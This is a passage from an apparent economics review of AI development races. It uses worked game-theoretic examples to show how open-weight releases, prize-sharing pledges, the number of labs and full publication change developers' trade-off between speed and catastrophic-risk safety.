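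∂ log π/∂t ≤ λ.

If an open release halves profits at every level of technology, the expected gain falls to 15 and the expected loss to 10, and the firm makes the same decision as before. Cutting profits by the same percentage at every level of technology has no effect on when firms stop, just as e didn't change when both places in the race lost half their value. Fudenberg and Koh do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their rule, which uses the derivative of log π. Multiplying π by a constant c only adds log c to log π, and the derivative of log c is zero.

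The decision does depend on how steeply profits rise with technology. In one example, each firm earns a share of a market whose value grows at rate β as the firm's own technology improves. A second parameter, γ, sets how strongly a technological advantage shifts market share. For two equally advanced firms, the proportional gain from scaling is β + γ/2, whatever the size of the market.

With β = 0.3 and a hazard rate that starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4, neither firm will take the technology past 3.5 units when γ = 1, if each immediately sees when the other stops. That limit falls to 2.5 units when γ = 0.5, and to 1.0 when γ = 0, which means an advantage wins no extra customers. A release could therefore shorten this race by making customers care less about who has the best model, but not by making them all pay 30 percent less.

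A less uniform loss of revenue can prolong the race. In another example, two firms compete in how much they sell, and better technology lowers a firm's production costs. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms in a larger market stop earlier, because their margins are already high and a further cost reduction adds little in percentage terms. With a starting cost of 1 per unit and a constant hazard rate of 0.5, the ceiling is 0.59 if the highest price any buyer would pay is 5. If free models reduced that price to 3, the ceiling would rise to 1.10.

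These results assume that a disaster destroys only profits. Suppose the firm with future profits of 1,000 would also lose 400 of other value, such as an unrelated business. Another month of scaling still brings an expected gain of 30, but the expected loss is now 2 percent of 1,400, or 28, so the firm continues by a narrow margin. If its profits halve, the gain is 15 and the loss is 2 percent of 900, or 18, so it stops. A general fall in profits makes the firm more careful here because the fall does not reduce the other 400.

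The risk might also persist after everyone has stopped, for instance because existing systems remain dangerous. In that case, stopping avoids only the risk that further scaling would add. With a discount rate r, the firm stops when the proportional gain from scaling falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard and λ′ is the rate at which it grows with technology. If r = 0.1 and λ′ = 0.05, a firm facing a hazard of 0.1 stops once the gain has fallen to 25 percent. At a hazard of 0.4, it keeps scaling until the gain is only 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect because the firm, like a bank whose charter has become worthless, has little future value to protect.

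### Sharing the prize

A Windfall Clause lowers the value of winning and can raise the value of losing. In the earlier example, where the teams pledged half their winnings, the leader would do best with a pledge of about 53 percent, according to the formulas of Bova and colleagues. That pledge is just enough to bring safety to 1, and it raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.60 without a clause to 0.79. A larger pledge would reduce the leader's payoff without increasing safety.

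Bova and colleagues also ask whether firms would sign the clause before they know who is ahead. For two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of µ = 2, both gain by pledging everything if they value each donated unit at least about 0.6 times as much as a unit they keep. Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from safety. The clause would take effect only if every competitor joined, so no firm would risk giving up profits alone. The weak point is enforcement, because a company that has won the race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

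An open release doesn't have this problem, because a laggard can release its weights without anyone's consent and a later winner can't take them back. But a Windfall Clause gives money to causes that the losers also value, whereas an open release may leave them with nothing.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines prize-sharing in a model first circulated in December 2025. Two players decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI system before the other does. Deployment costs I. With probability π, now a probability and not a profit, the system is safe and creates value V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D. The payoffs are

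leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π),

however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose V = 20, π = 0.8, D = 100, I = 10 and the follower gets nothing. Deploying has an expected payoff of 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, while letting the other player deploy has an expected payoff of −20. Each player therefore wants to deploy first, though both would be better off if nobody did. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, above which leading is better than following, to 37.5, above which deploying has a positive expected payoff. Doubling D to 200 raises the upper limit to 62.5 but doesn't change the lower one, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring either player.

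The size of the disaster cancels out in Tan's model because Tan assumes that a disaster is equally likely whoever deploys. In the Armstrong model, the laggard must give up an amount Δ of safety to overtake, so W + K stays in the calculation. If the laggard could overtake without adding risk, Δ would be 0 and the size of the disaster would cancel out there too.

Sharing the prize raises the value at which players rush to deploy. Tan calculates that the region closes once the follower's share reaches

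S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 40 percent in the example. Another remedy is a penalty that only the deploying player pays, because a cost that falls on one side doesn't cancel. To bring deployment into line with the interests of both players, the penalty would have to be 2D, which Tan concedes nobody could afford if D stands for global ruin.

Lower profits can also prevent deployment in this model without any sharing. If V falls from 20 to 10 while the deployment cost stays at 10, leading is no longer better than following. But once a developer has spent that money, it will want to lead for any positive V, as long as the follower gets less than half.

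A developer may also want to win because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it believes that its system would be safe with probability 0.8 and the rival's with probability 0.7. It then expects deploying first to reduce the risk of a disaster costing 100 by ten percentage points, which is worth 10 to it. That covers the whole deployment cost, so it would go first even if falling prices reduced V to zero.

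Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find similar behaviour among firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

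All of this reasoning assumes that if one developer holds back, another will go ahead. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers two players who could both refrain from building the system, in which case each gets 0. If one of them builds it alone, and the probability of disaster is p, its expected payoff is (1 − p)W − pK. A joint pause is stable if this is negative, which means that

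p > W/(W + K).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough for a joint pause to hold. L doesn't appear in the condition, because nobody loses to a rival during a joint pause. L matters only to a player who expects the other to build, and that player will build too as long as winning is better than losing.

A release that greatly reduces the value of second place can therefore make a race more dangerous but a joint pause easier to sustain. In the last row of the table of releases, W falls from 10 to 8 and L from 5 to 1. If K = 40, this raises e from 0.10 to about 0.15, so a leader with a small lead takes more risk. But the probability of disaster above which a joint pause is stable falls from 20 percent to about 17 percent, because breaking the pause brings a smaller reward.

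## Profits on today's model and profits on the next one

Developers also earn money during a race from the models they sell. How much these sales make a developer hurry depends on how much more its next model would earn than its current one. Suppose the leader earns 60 a month now and would earn 100 with its next model, so advancing is worth 40 a month. A laggard then publishes a free equivalent of the current model. If the leader's profit falls to 10 and the next model would still earn 90, advancing is worth 80. The leader earns less at both stages but has twice as much reason to hurry. If buyers instead expect a free equivalent of the next model soon after its launch, that model might earn only 30, and advancing is worth 20.

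### Arrow's replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether a monopolist gains more from an invention than an inventor would by licensing it to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 10 − p units at price p, each unit costs 6 to make, and the invention cuts that cost to 2.

Before the invention, the monopolist's best price is 8, at which it sells 2 units and earns 4. Afterwards it charges 6, sells 4 units and earns 16, for a gain of 12. In the competitive industry, firms sell at cost and earn nothing. The inventor can charge them a royalty of 4 per unit on 4 units and earn 16. The monopolist gains 4 less because the new profit replaces the 4 it was already earning, which economists call the replacement effect.

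For a smaller invention that cuts the cost from 6 to 4, the monopolist gains 5 and the inventor 8. The inventor's reward is 1.6 times the monopolist's, compared with 1.33 times for the larger invention. Existing profits therefore reduce a monopolist's incentive to invent by a larger proportion when the next improvement is small.

Arrow assumes that only the monopolist can invent in its market, which isn't true of an AI leader. *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D* (Cozzi, 2007) shows that the replacement effect can vanish when many firms compete in research. If rivals will make the leader's model obsolete at the same time whether or not the leader does research, its own research doesn't reduce its profits on today's model. The leader then already has a strong reason to advance, and a free copy of its current model adds little to that reason.

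Arrow's ranking can also reverse when the invention is a new product instead of a cheaper way to make an old one. *Product Innovation Incentives* models customers with different tastes and compares a monopolist that would sell both products with an innovator whose rival sells the old one. The monopolist has more reason to introduce the new product if the new product is better than the old one. A free copy of today's AI model likewise competes with the leader's next model, so the copy can lower the leader's profits after an advance as well as before it.

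### When a free model lowers both profits

Suppose a customer values the leader's current model at 10, its next model at 16 and the best free model at 4. The leader can charge up to 6 now and 12 after advancing, a gain of 6. If a better free model worth 10 is released, those prices fall to 0 and 6, and the gain is still 6. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a similar result for a provider that bargains with the firms using its model. Open-weight models give those firms a better alternative, which reduces the provider's fees but not its investment in safety.

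That example keeps the number of customers fixed. *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations* (Mookherjee and Ray, 1991) shows that the gain from advancing can rise or fall once sales respond to the rival's costs. In the table below, buyers again take 10 − p units, and an improvement cuts the leader's unit cost from 4 to 3. The rival's unit cost is 6, or 5 after it has copied some of the leader's technology.

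| Firms compete by choosing | Rival's cost | Leader's profit before | Leader's profit after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prices | 6 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| prices | 5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| quantities | 6 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| quantities | 5 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 3.6 |

Under price competition, the leader charges just under the rival's cost. If the rival's cost falls, the leader has to lower its price and sells more units, so a cut in its own cost saves money on more units. Under quantity competition, the leader loses sales when the rival's cost falls, so the same cut saves money on fewer units. The leader's profits fall in both cases, but its incentive to advance rises only under price competition.

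This result for price competition assumes the two products are identical. Mookherjee and Ray note that it can reverse when customers see the products as different. AI models fit the second case better, since Taboga observes that many users keep paying several times the price of an open model. A release is therefore less likely to speed up the leader than the price rows suggest.

### Step-by-step innovation

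The rivals in that model can only copy. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; published in a journal in 2001) lets both firms in an industry do research. A firm that is behind must draw level before it can take the lead. It can catch up through its own research or by copying the leader, which happens at a rate h even if the firm spends nothing.

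*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses a simpler version in which a firm can lead by at most one step. The leader earns π and the laggard earns nothing. When the firms are level, each earns (1 − z)π, where z measures competition. At z = 0.5 they collude fully and split the leader's profit, and at z = 1 they undercut each other until neither earns anything. A firm that moves from level to ahead therefore gains zπ, which is larger when competition is stronger.

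If research costs rise with the square of effort and firms don't discount the future, the rate at which each level firm innovates is

R₀ = √(h² + 2zπ) − h,

and a laggard's own research lets it catch up at the rate

R₁ = √(h² + R₀² + 2π) − h − R₀.

Fiercer competition raises R₀, because level firms innovate to escape it, but lowers R₁, because a laggard expects less profit from catching up. The next table uses π = 0.5 and h = 0.3. Its last column gives the rate at which the industry's best technology advances.

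| Competition, z | Level firm's research, R₀ | Laggard's research, R₁ | Share of time level | Rate of advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 42% | 0.393 |
| 0.725 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 33% | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 27% | 0.395 |

As competition increases, the rate of advance first rises and then falls, which is the "inverted U". When competition is weak, the firms are often level, so its effect of making level firms work harder matters most. When it is strong, the firms are usually one step apart, so its effect of discouraging the laggard matters more. The curve is nearly flat with these numbers, and with other values of π and h it only rises or only falls.

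Suppose a laggard catches up with the leader and then publishes its weights. The two could then no longer keep prices high, which moves z towards 1. If nothing else changed, the leader's research would rise from as little as 0.47 to 0.74. A developer still a step behind would have less reason to catch up, because it could no longer sell an equally good model at a profit.

But a release also makes copying easier, which raises h. With z = 1, a level firm's research falls from 0.74 at h = 0.3 to 0.41 at h = 1 and 0.16 at h = 3, because any lead it gains disappears sooner. The overall rate of advance rises from 0.40 to 0.46 and then falls to 0.29. It rises at first because laggards catch up sooner, and level firms do more research than firms already ahead.

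In the fuller model, where leads can grow beyond one step, Aghion, Harris and colleagues also find that a little imitation usually speeds up growth, but a lot stops it. The exception, which matters for free models, is that even a little imitation slows growth when competition between level firms is close to perfect and innovations aren't very large. They find less support for the falling half of the inverted U in competition itself, where more competition slows growth. It appears only when innovations are much larger than is consistent with growth and research spending in the United States.

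### Evidence for the inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues looked for the pattern among 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They grouped the companies into 17 industries, which gave 354 observations, each of one industry in one year. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition, c, as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin.

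Their preferred regression controls for permanent differences between industries and for shocks common to all industries in a year. The logarithm of expected patents varies with 387.46c − 204.55c², which peaks at c ≈ 0.947, a profit margin of about 5 percent. The median industry's margin was also 5 percent, so the sample covers both sides of the peak. These coefficients imply about 36 percent fewer patents at a margin of 10 percent than at the peak, and 44 percent fewer at zero.

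Innovation can also affect competition, for instance when a successful inventor drives out its rivals. To isolate the effect of competition, the team used policy changes that had little to do with innovation: privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and orders from the British competition authority. The estimates hardly changed. When they measured innovation by research spending, for which they had less data, they found the same shape, but it was not statistically significant.

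Later studies disagree. *Innovation and competition* (2012) uses the same British data but allows the relationship to change in the early 1980s. With that change, the inverted U disappears. More competition goes with more innovation up to 1982, and there is no relationship from 1983. Another paper titled *Competition and Innovation* (Hashmi, 2013) finds a mildly negative relationship among listed American manufacturers. Hashmi suggests that British firms were closer to each other technologically, so more of them were trying to escape competition, but adds that differences in the data could also explain the result. A study of Dutch industry supported the inverted U, according to *An empirical model of fleet modernization* (2024).

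Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, fitted a more flexible curve to the original data and put the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99 percent. This result depends on assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman also questions whether patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition, and notes that the regression relates patents to margins in the same year, although research takes time. The evidence for two opposing effects is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular turning point. A peak estimated from British industries of the 1970s and 1980s also can't show which side of it an AI developer is on.

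### How long a new model stays profitable

If a laggard keeps publishing models, the key variable is how soon each release follows the leader's. The closest model to this case is Mookherjee and Ray's, in which the leader has a stock of improvements ready to adopt, each at a fixed cost, while its rivals' costs gradually fall towards its own. Under price competition, the leader adopts the next improvement once its rivals' costs have fallen to a certain threshold.

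Faster copying hastens adoption by bringing the rivals to any given level sooner. But it also delays adoption by lowering the threshold, because the improvement will earn money for less time. The leader waits a long time when copying is very slow, because it is under little pressure to move. It also waits a long time when copying is close to a critical speed, above which it never adopts the improvement. Because the improvements already exist, the model describes the timing of launches better than it describes research.

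An example, which is not from their paper, shows both effects. Suppose the leader earns 10 a month when nobody offers a free equivalent of its newest model, and nothing when somebody does. It develops one model at a time. A model that takes T months to develop costs 180/T, so halving the time doubles the cost. A free equivalent appears d months after each launch.

Launching more often than every d months would only replace a model that still earns its full profit. If the leader launches less often than that, each model earns 10d in total, and average profit per month is

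(10d − 180/T)/T.

This is highest at T = 36/d. The leader therefore launches every d months or every 36/d months, whichever is longer.

| Months until a free equivalent | Months between launches | Cost of each model | Average profit per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 15 | 8.75 |
| 9 | 9 | 20 | 7.78 |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 9 | 20 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 36 | 5 | 0.14 |
| 0 | never | – | 0 |

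If open models trail the leader by six months instead of twelve, the leader launches twice as often, even though its profit falls by over 40 percent. If they trail by only three months, the leader returns to its original pace because it has too little time to recover the cost of hurrying. It launches every nine months whether the delay is nine months or four, although its profit is more than three times as high with the longer delay. Whether a leader will speed up or slow down therefore can't be predicted from a fall in its profits.

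In the last row, everyone expects the laggard to match each new model at once. The leader then has no time to earn back its costs, so a leader seeking profit stops developing new models. A single unexpected match instead gives the leader a reason to launch its next model sooner. Suppose the leader planned to launch every twelve months and a free equivalent of its current model appears after six, but the next model will still have a full year without one. Launching the next model a month earlier is now worth 10, whereas it was worth nothing before the free equivalent appeared.

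Horowitz and Lai (1996), in *Patent Length and the Rate of Innovation*, find that longer patents make innovations larger but less frequent. The leader in the example likewise launches less often when its models stay profitable for longer than six months, though the example leaves out any change in the size of the improvements.

The turning point at six months depends on the invented costs and on how much the leader still earns after its model is matched. If the leader kept 4 of the 10 through loyal customers, only 6 would depend on a new launch, and with a six-month delay it would launch every ten months instead of every six. If each new model also brought in extra revenue, the leader might already be launching before a free equivalent arrived, in which case a somewhat shorter delay would make no difference.

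### Innovation without disasters

None of these models of innovation includes a disaster. Economists built them to study productivity and growth, so the models treat faster innovation as a benefit. In the launch example, hurrying costs only money, but in the model of Armstrong and colleagues it reduces safety. Speeding up makes a leader less careful if it does so by shortening its safety tests, but not necessarily if it buys more chips.

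If developing the next model could cause a disaster that destroys all of the leader's profits, an equal loss of profits on the current and next models makes the leader willing to take more risk, because it has less to lose. The same is true of a bank whose charter has lost value. Suppose the leader's current model will earn 100 in total and its next would earn 130. Ignoring development costs, the leader would accept a risk of disaster of up to 23 percent. If a release reduces both amounts by 60, the leader would accept up to 43 percent, although advancing safely is still worth an extra 30.

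## Number of labs, prize size and full publication in a calibrated race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models several AI companies, or labs, racing through the last stage of AI development. The labs share the risk of a catastrophe, and hurrying adds directly to that risk. Gan puts a number on every quantity, so the model gives the size of each effect as well as its direction, including how far the risk falls when the prize shrinks and how far it rises when another lab joins.

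### A race through the takeoff period

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among serving customers, safety research and research on more capable models. Safety research always gets 5 percent. A lab chooses only the share for capability research, and keeps it constant throughout the race.

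A lab that uses half of its computing power for capability research finishes in 18 months. If it cuts that share to 25 percent, it still finishes in 22.1 months, because research has diminishing returns and a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI. Part of the hazard comes from running a powerful system and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both parts, and a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later stage by about 0.36. A catastrophe at any lab leaves every lab with nothing.

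An extra month of development therefore lets the labs learn more about safety before they reach the most dangerous systems, but it also exposes them for a month longer to the systems they already have. At full speed, the extra knowledge removes about 11 percentage points of cumulative hazard and the extra exposure adds back about 2.6, for a net reduction of 8.3, which Gan calls the value of a month. If all the labs took one more month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. If safety research taught the labs nothing, delay would only lengthen their exposure, and they would have no reason to slow down even if they all acted together.

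Every lab that survives the takeoff period has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. In the earlier formula with separate payoffs, first place would be worth Π + B, second place B and a disaster 0. Gan sets Π at 3B, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. As in the Armstrong model, sales along the way don't count toward the payoffs.

Finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A logit contest turns differences in finishing dates into probabilities of winning, and its parameter κ (kappa) measures decisiveness, or how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year before two rivals that finish together wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three finish together.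 If κ were zero, the winner would be random regardless of speed.

### The hurdle for a month's delay

A lab slows down only if the hazard it avoids outweighs what the delay costs it. Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the smallest value of a month at which a lab accepts one more month of delay:

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

N is the number of labs. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month, so a payoff is worth 0.25 percent less to a lab if it arrives a month later.

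Under the formula, a lab that is level with two others gains 0.25 percent from discounting if it finishes a month sooner. It also raises its chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. With a prize of 3B, this is worth 0.05B, or 2.5 percent of the 2B that each lab can expect if there is no catastrophe, for a total gain of 2.75 percent.

The lab weighs this gain against the added hazard. Each lab's system accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard, so a lab that delays alone removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove. It accepts the delay only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, so the value of a month must be at least 8.25 percent.

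Of that 8.25 percent, 0.25 percentage points are ordinary discounting. Another 0.5 arises because each lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for the other two, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize. If a common rule set the same research share for every lab, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent, because the labs together bear all of the hazard and none gains on another by speeding up.

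The prize share, Π/(Π + NB), is the prize's fraction of everything the labs could earn. With three labs and Π = 3B, it is 0.50. If an open release reduces Π and B by the same percentage, the prize share and the hurdle stay the same, as in the earlier example where both places lost half their value. If a release instead halves B and leaves Π unchanged, the labs would race harder despite being poorer, because the prize share rises to 0.67 and the hurdle to 10.75 percent.

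### What a smaller prize or another lab does

The table gives Gan's results, with hurdles calculated from the formula. Unless the first column gives a different value, there are three labs, the prize is 3B and κ is 0.075.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
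| Prize of B (prize share 0.25) | 4.5 | 8.4% | 29.4 | 48.7% |
| Prize of 9B (prize share 0.75) | 12.0 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| No contest (κ = 0) | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Halving the prize share from 0.50 to 0.25 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 48.7 percent. This is a large effect, but it requires a large cut in the prize. If B stays the same, Π has to fall by two thirds, from 3B to B. Halving κ has the same effect, because the hurdle depends only on the product of κ and the prize share when the number of labs is fixed. Either change lowers the risk almost as much as the best common rule that delays the labs by no more than a year, which would lower it to 47 percent.

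Adding a fourth lab raises the risk to 81 percent, and so does tripling the prize. In both cases the labs put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capability research and leave nothing for customers. They can't go any faster, so adding a fifth lab doesn't raise the risk further. Because the baseline is already close to this maximum speed, the risk can fall much more than it can rise.

Growth in computing power helps explain the very low research shares in the last two rows. Computing power increases almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, so a lab that spends 0.06 percent of it on capability research still finishes.

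One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab adopts the common rule's research share, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up when Π/B is below N(N − 2), which is 3 for three labs. The baseline is exactly at that boundary, so an open release that reduced Π without reducing B would lead rivals to speed up if one lab slowed slightly.

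Making the labs spend more on safety also helps less than one might expect. When they devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety research instead of 5 percent, they use the other 75 percent for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is still 53.6 percent. They have less reason to slow down because the same pace of research is now less dangerous. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits of safety controls but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce the risk without removing the labs' reason to race.

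### How the assumptions shape the results

The baseline's 18 months, 75 percent and three companies are scenario assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes a prize share of 0.50 and chooses κ so that three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The baseline row is therefore not evidence that real labs race at this speed or that racing is this dangerous. The differences between the rows are results of the model, but they depend on the same inputs.

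These results change considerably if the baseline risk is 25 percent. A delay then removes less risk, and the value of a month at full speed falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. A much weaker contest is enough to keep the labs at full speed. The formula gives a κ of about 0.01, at which a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only 1.1. Removing the contest lowers the risk from 25 to about 10 percent, a smaller proportional fall than the one from 75 to 12 percent.

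The share of the danger that comes from the prize depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first, because the two reinforce each other. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab instead first had to count all the hazard from its own research while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39 percent of the gap. The two orders average 65 percent. With a baseline risk of 25 percent, the corresponding figures are 69, 20 and 44 percent, so in that case the hazard externality matters more on average than the contest.

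If the baseline risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push the labs past the 50 percent research share even without a contest, so a smaller prize can't bring them below it. Gan notes that the median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

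The effect of adding a lab depends on how the total hazard changes. In the baseline, Gan divides a fixed amount of hazard among the labs, so when a fourth joins, each existing lab's share falls from a third to a quarter. This isolates the change in incentives, but it is unrealistic because a new lab wouldn't make the other labs' systems safer.

Gan therefore also solves a version in which each lab's hazard stays the same as others join. The hurdle becomes

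3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB),

where the 3 is the number of labs in the baseline. For two, three, four and five labs, this gives 7.5, 8.3, 8.0 and 7.5 percent. A fourth or fifth lab now makes each lab slightly less hurried, because in a larger field each is less likely to win and gains less from a small improvement in its odds.

The overall risk still rises because the number of dangerous systems grows. Five labs have the same hurdle as two and work at the same pace, but together they create 2.5 times the hazard. Calculated from Gan's figures, the probability of catastrophe would be 51 to 60 percent with two labs and 83 to 90 percent with five. If an open release created a new contender under these assumptions, the main danger would be the newcomer's own system, and making the other labs more cautious would only partly offset it.

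All the labs in these calculations start from the same position, with no leader or laggard. A release can enter the model only as a change in Π, B, κ or N. As in the Armstrong model, no lab can change its pace during the race.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Each lab in Gan's model has its own chips, so a new lab adds to the industry's total computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead study firms that share a fixed pool of resources. They find that splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety toward speed and raises the risk of disaster.

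In a simple invented race, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the probability that its system is safe equals the share of its budget spent on safety. Only a safe win pays anything. With n equal firms, each does best by spending (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed. If two firms share a pool of 60, together they spend 20 on speed and 40 on safety, and the probability of disaster is 33 percent. If five firms share it, they spend about 27 on speed and 33 on safety, and the probability is 44 percent. A firm with few rivals already wins often, so it gains less from extra speed and loses more by cutting safety.

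In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the critical number of firms above which they race at an expected loss depends on what they stand to gain and lose, so it varies by industry. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk changes direction at the critical number. According to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, extra resources can improve safety when there are fewer firms, because the firms then use them for safety as well as speed.

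Commitments also work better here than in Gan's model. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm credibly commits to slowing down and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A new contender can even reduce the danger if it is a public project that puts safety first, because it encourages private firms to be more careful.

A developer that becomes a contender with the help of free weights could fit either model. If it hires researchers and rents chips that existing labs would otherwise have used, it splits the same pool of resources among more labs. If it brings its own researchers and chips, as a state-backed lab might, Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab fits better.

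### If every lab publishes everything

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published all its findings on capability immediately. All the labs would then share one frontier, which would advance according to their average research effort. No lab could get ahead, so each would win the prize with probability 1/N however hard it worked.

Publication also removes the hazard externality. If one of three labs increases its research by 3 units, the average rises by 1 unit, which brings every lab's finishing date forward and raises the shared hazard. That lab gets the same benefit from finishing sooner, and bears the same added danger, as if all three had increased their research by 1 unit, so it chooses what a common rule would set for every lab. Its hurdle falls from 8.25 to 0.25 percent, the labs take 69 months to finish instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 6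 percent. Making the prize a lottery while keeping findings private would leave that probability at 12 percent.

This result is compatible with the Armstrong model, where two equally capable teams take no precautions at all, because those teams can still pull ahead by cutting safety. Under full publication, the labs stay level whatever they do, so the prize no longer rewards speed, even though it is as large as before. In these models, the danger of a narrow capability gap depends on whether a lab can win the race by taking a little more risk.

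Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this ideal:

- They come with a lag, which gives the publisher a head start until the release. At κ = 0.075, a lag of three months multiplies its odds against each rival by 1.25.
- Labs keep some research private, and can still get ahead with it.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

A laggard's open release differs from the ideal in a more basic way, because only one lab publishes. The leader's findings stay private, so it can still gain a lead by working faster, and it still ignores the danger its speed creates for others. The leader therefore faces the ordinary racing hurdle unless the release changes the prize, the value of its remaining business or the number of contenders. Published weights also contain only part of what a lab has learned.

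### Who gains from opening

Labs would have to want to publish for anything like Gan's ideal to come about. The race of Mladenovic and colleagues, where a player's payoff is its lead over its best rival, shows when they would. Suppose everyone starts with a closed model. Let g be what a developer gains by opening its own, d the position of a rival and h what that rival learns from the release. The developer gains by opening if

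g > max(d + h) − max(d),

where each maximum is taken over all its rivals. In other words, its own gain must exceed the rise in the position of its best rival, allowing for the possibility that a different rival becomes the best.

In the earlier example, opening helped the laggard because it gained 1 while its best rival, the leader at 10, gained only 0.2. The third developer gained 1.5 but stayed behind the laggard. If the third developer had started at 9.7, the release would have lifted it to 11.2, past the leader. The laggard's best rival would then have been at 11.2 instead of 10. That increase of 1.2 exceeds the laggard's own gain of 1, so opening would no longer have helped the laggard.

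Mladenovic and colleagues also let players open only part of a model, for instance by publishing just the weights. With the third developer at 9.7, the laggard would do best by opening about 23 percent. At that point the third developer catches up with the leader. Opening more would help the third developer, by then the laggard's strongest rival, more than it would help the laggard.

A leader has much less reason to publish. If the leader at 10 gained 1 from opening its model but the laggard at 6 learned enough to gain 3, the lead would shrink from 4 to 2. So the developers whose participation matters most for Gan's ideal are the most likely to stay closed. Everyone publishing can still be an equilibrium if each developer gains more from opening its own model than any rival gains from it, but a leader whose rivals are eager to copy it is unlikely to meet that condition.

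Since the players don't make choices about safety or earn profits, the model can help explain why laggards publish but not how their releases affect safety.

### Openness and the time available for safety

Openness can also leave a leader less time for precautions. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and has a safety method that would delay it by four months. It can use the method and still finish first. If rivals learn enough from published code and science to cut the lead to two months, the leader has to choose between using the method and winning. The same applies to any precaution that limits a system's performance. Openness about safety methods, or about the goals developers give their systems, is less likely to have this drawback because it does little to help rivals catch up.

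Gan's proposition about full publication fixes safety research at 5 percent, so it leaves out the possibility that labs cut safety work to launch first. Real labs with identical findings could still do this by shortening their tests. If an early launch won customers, the labs would race again, and safety work would be the main thing they could still cut.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a race in which two firms each choose between deploying an AI system immediately and testing it for a period first. A firm that deploys first gains a lasting advantage in market share. In the model, premature deployment becomes more likely when this advantage is larger or when the firms' technologies are more similar.

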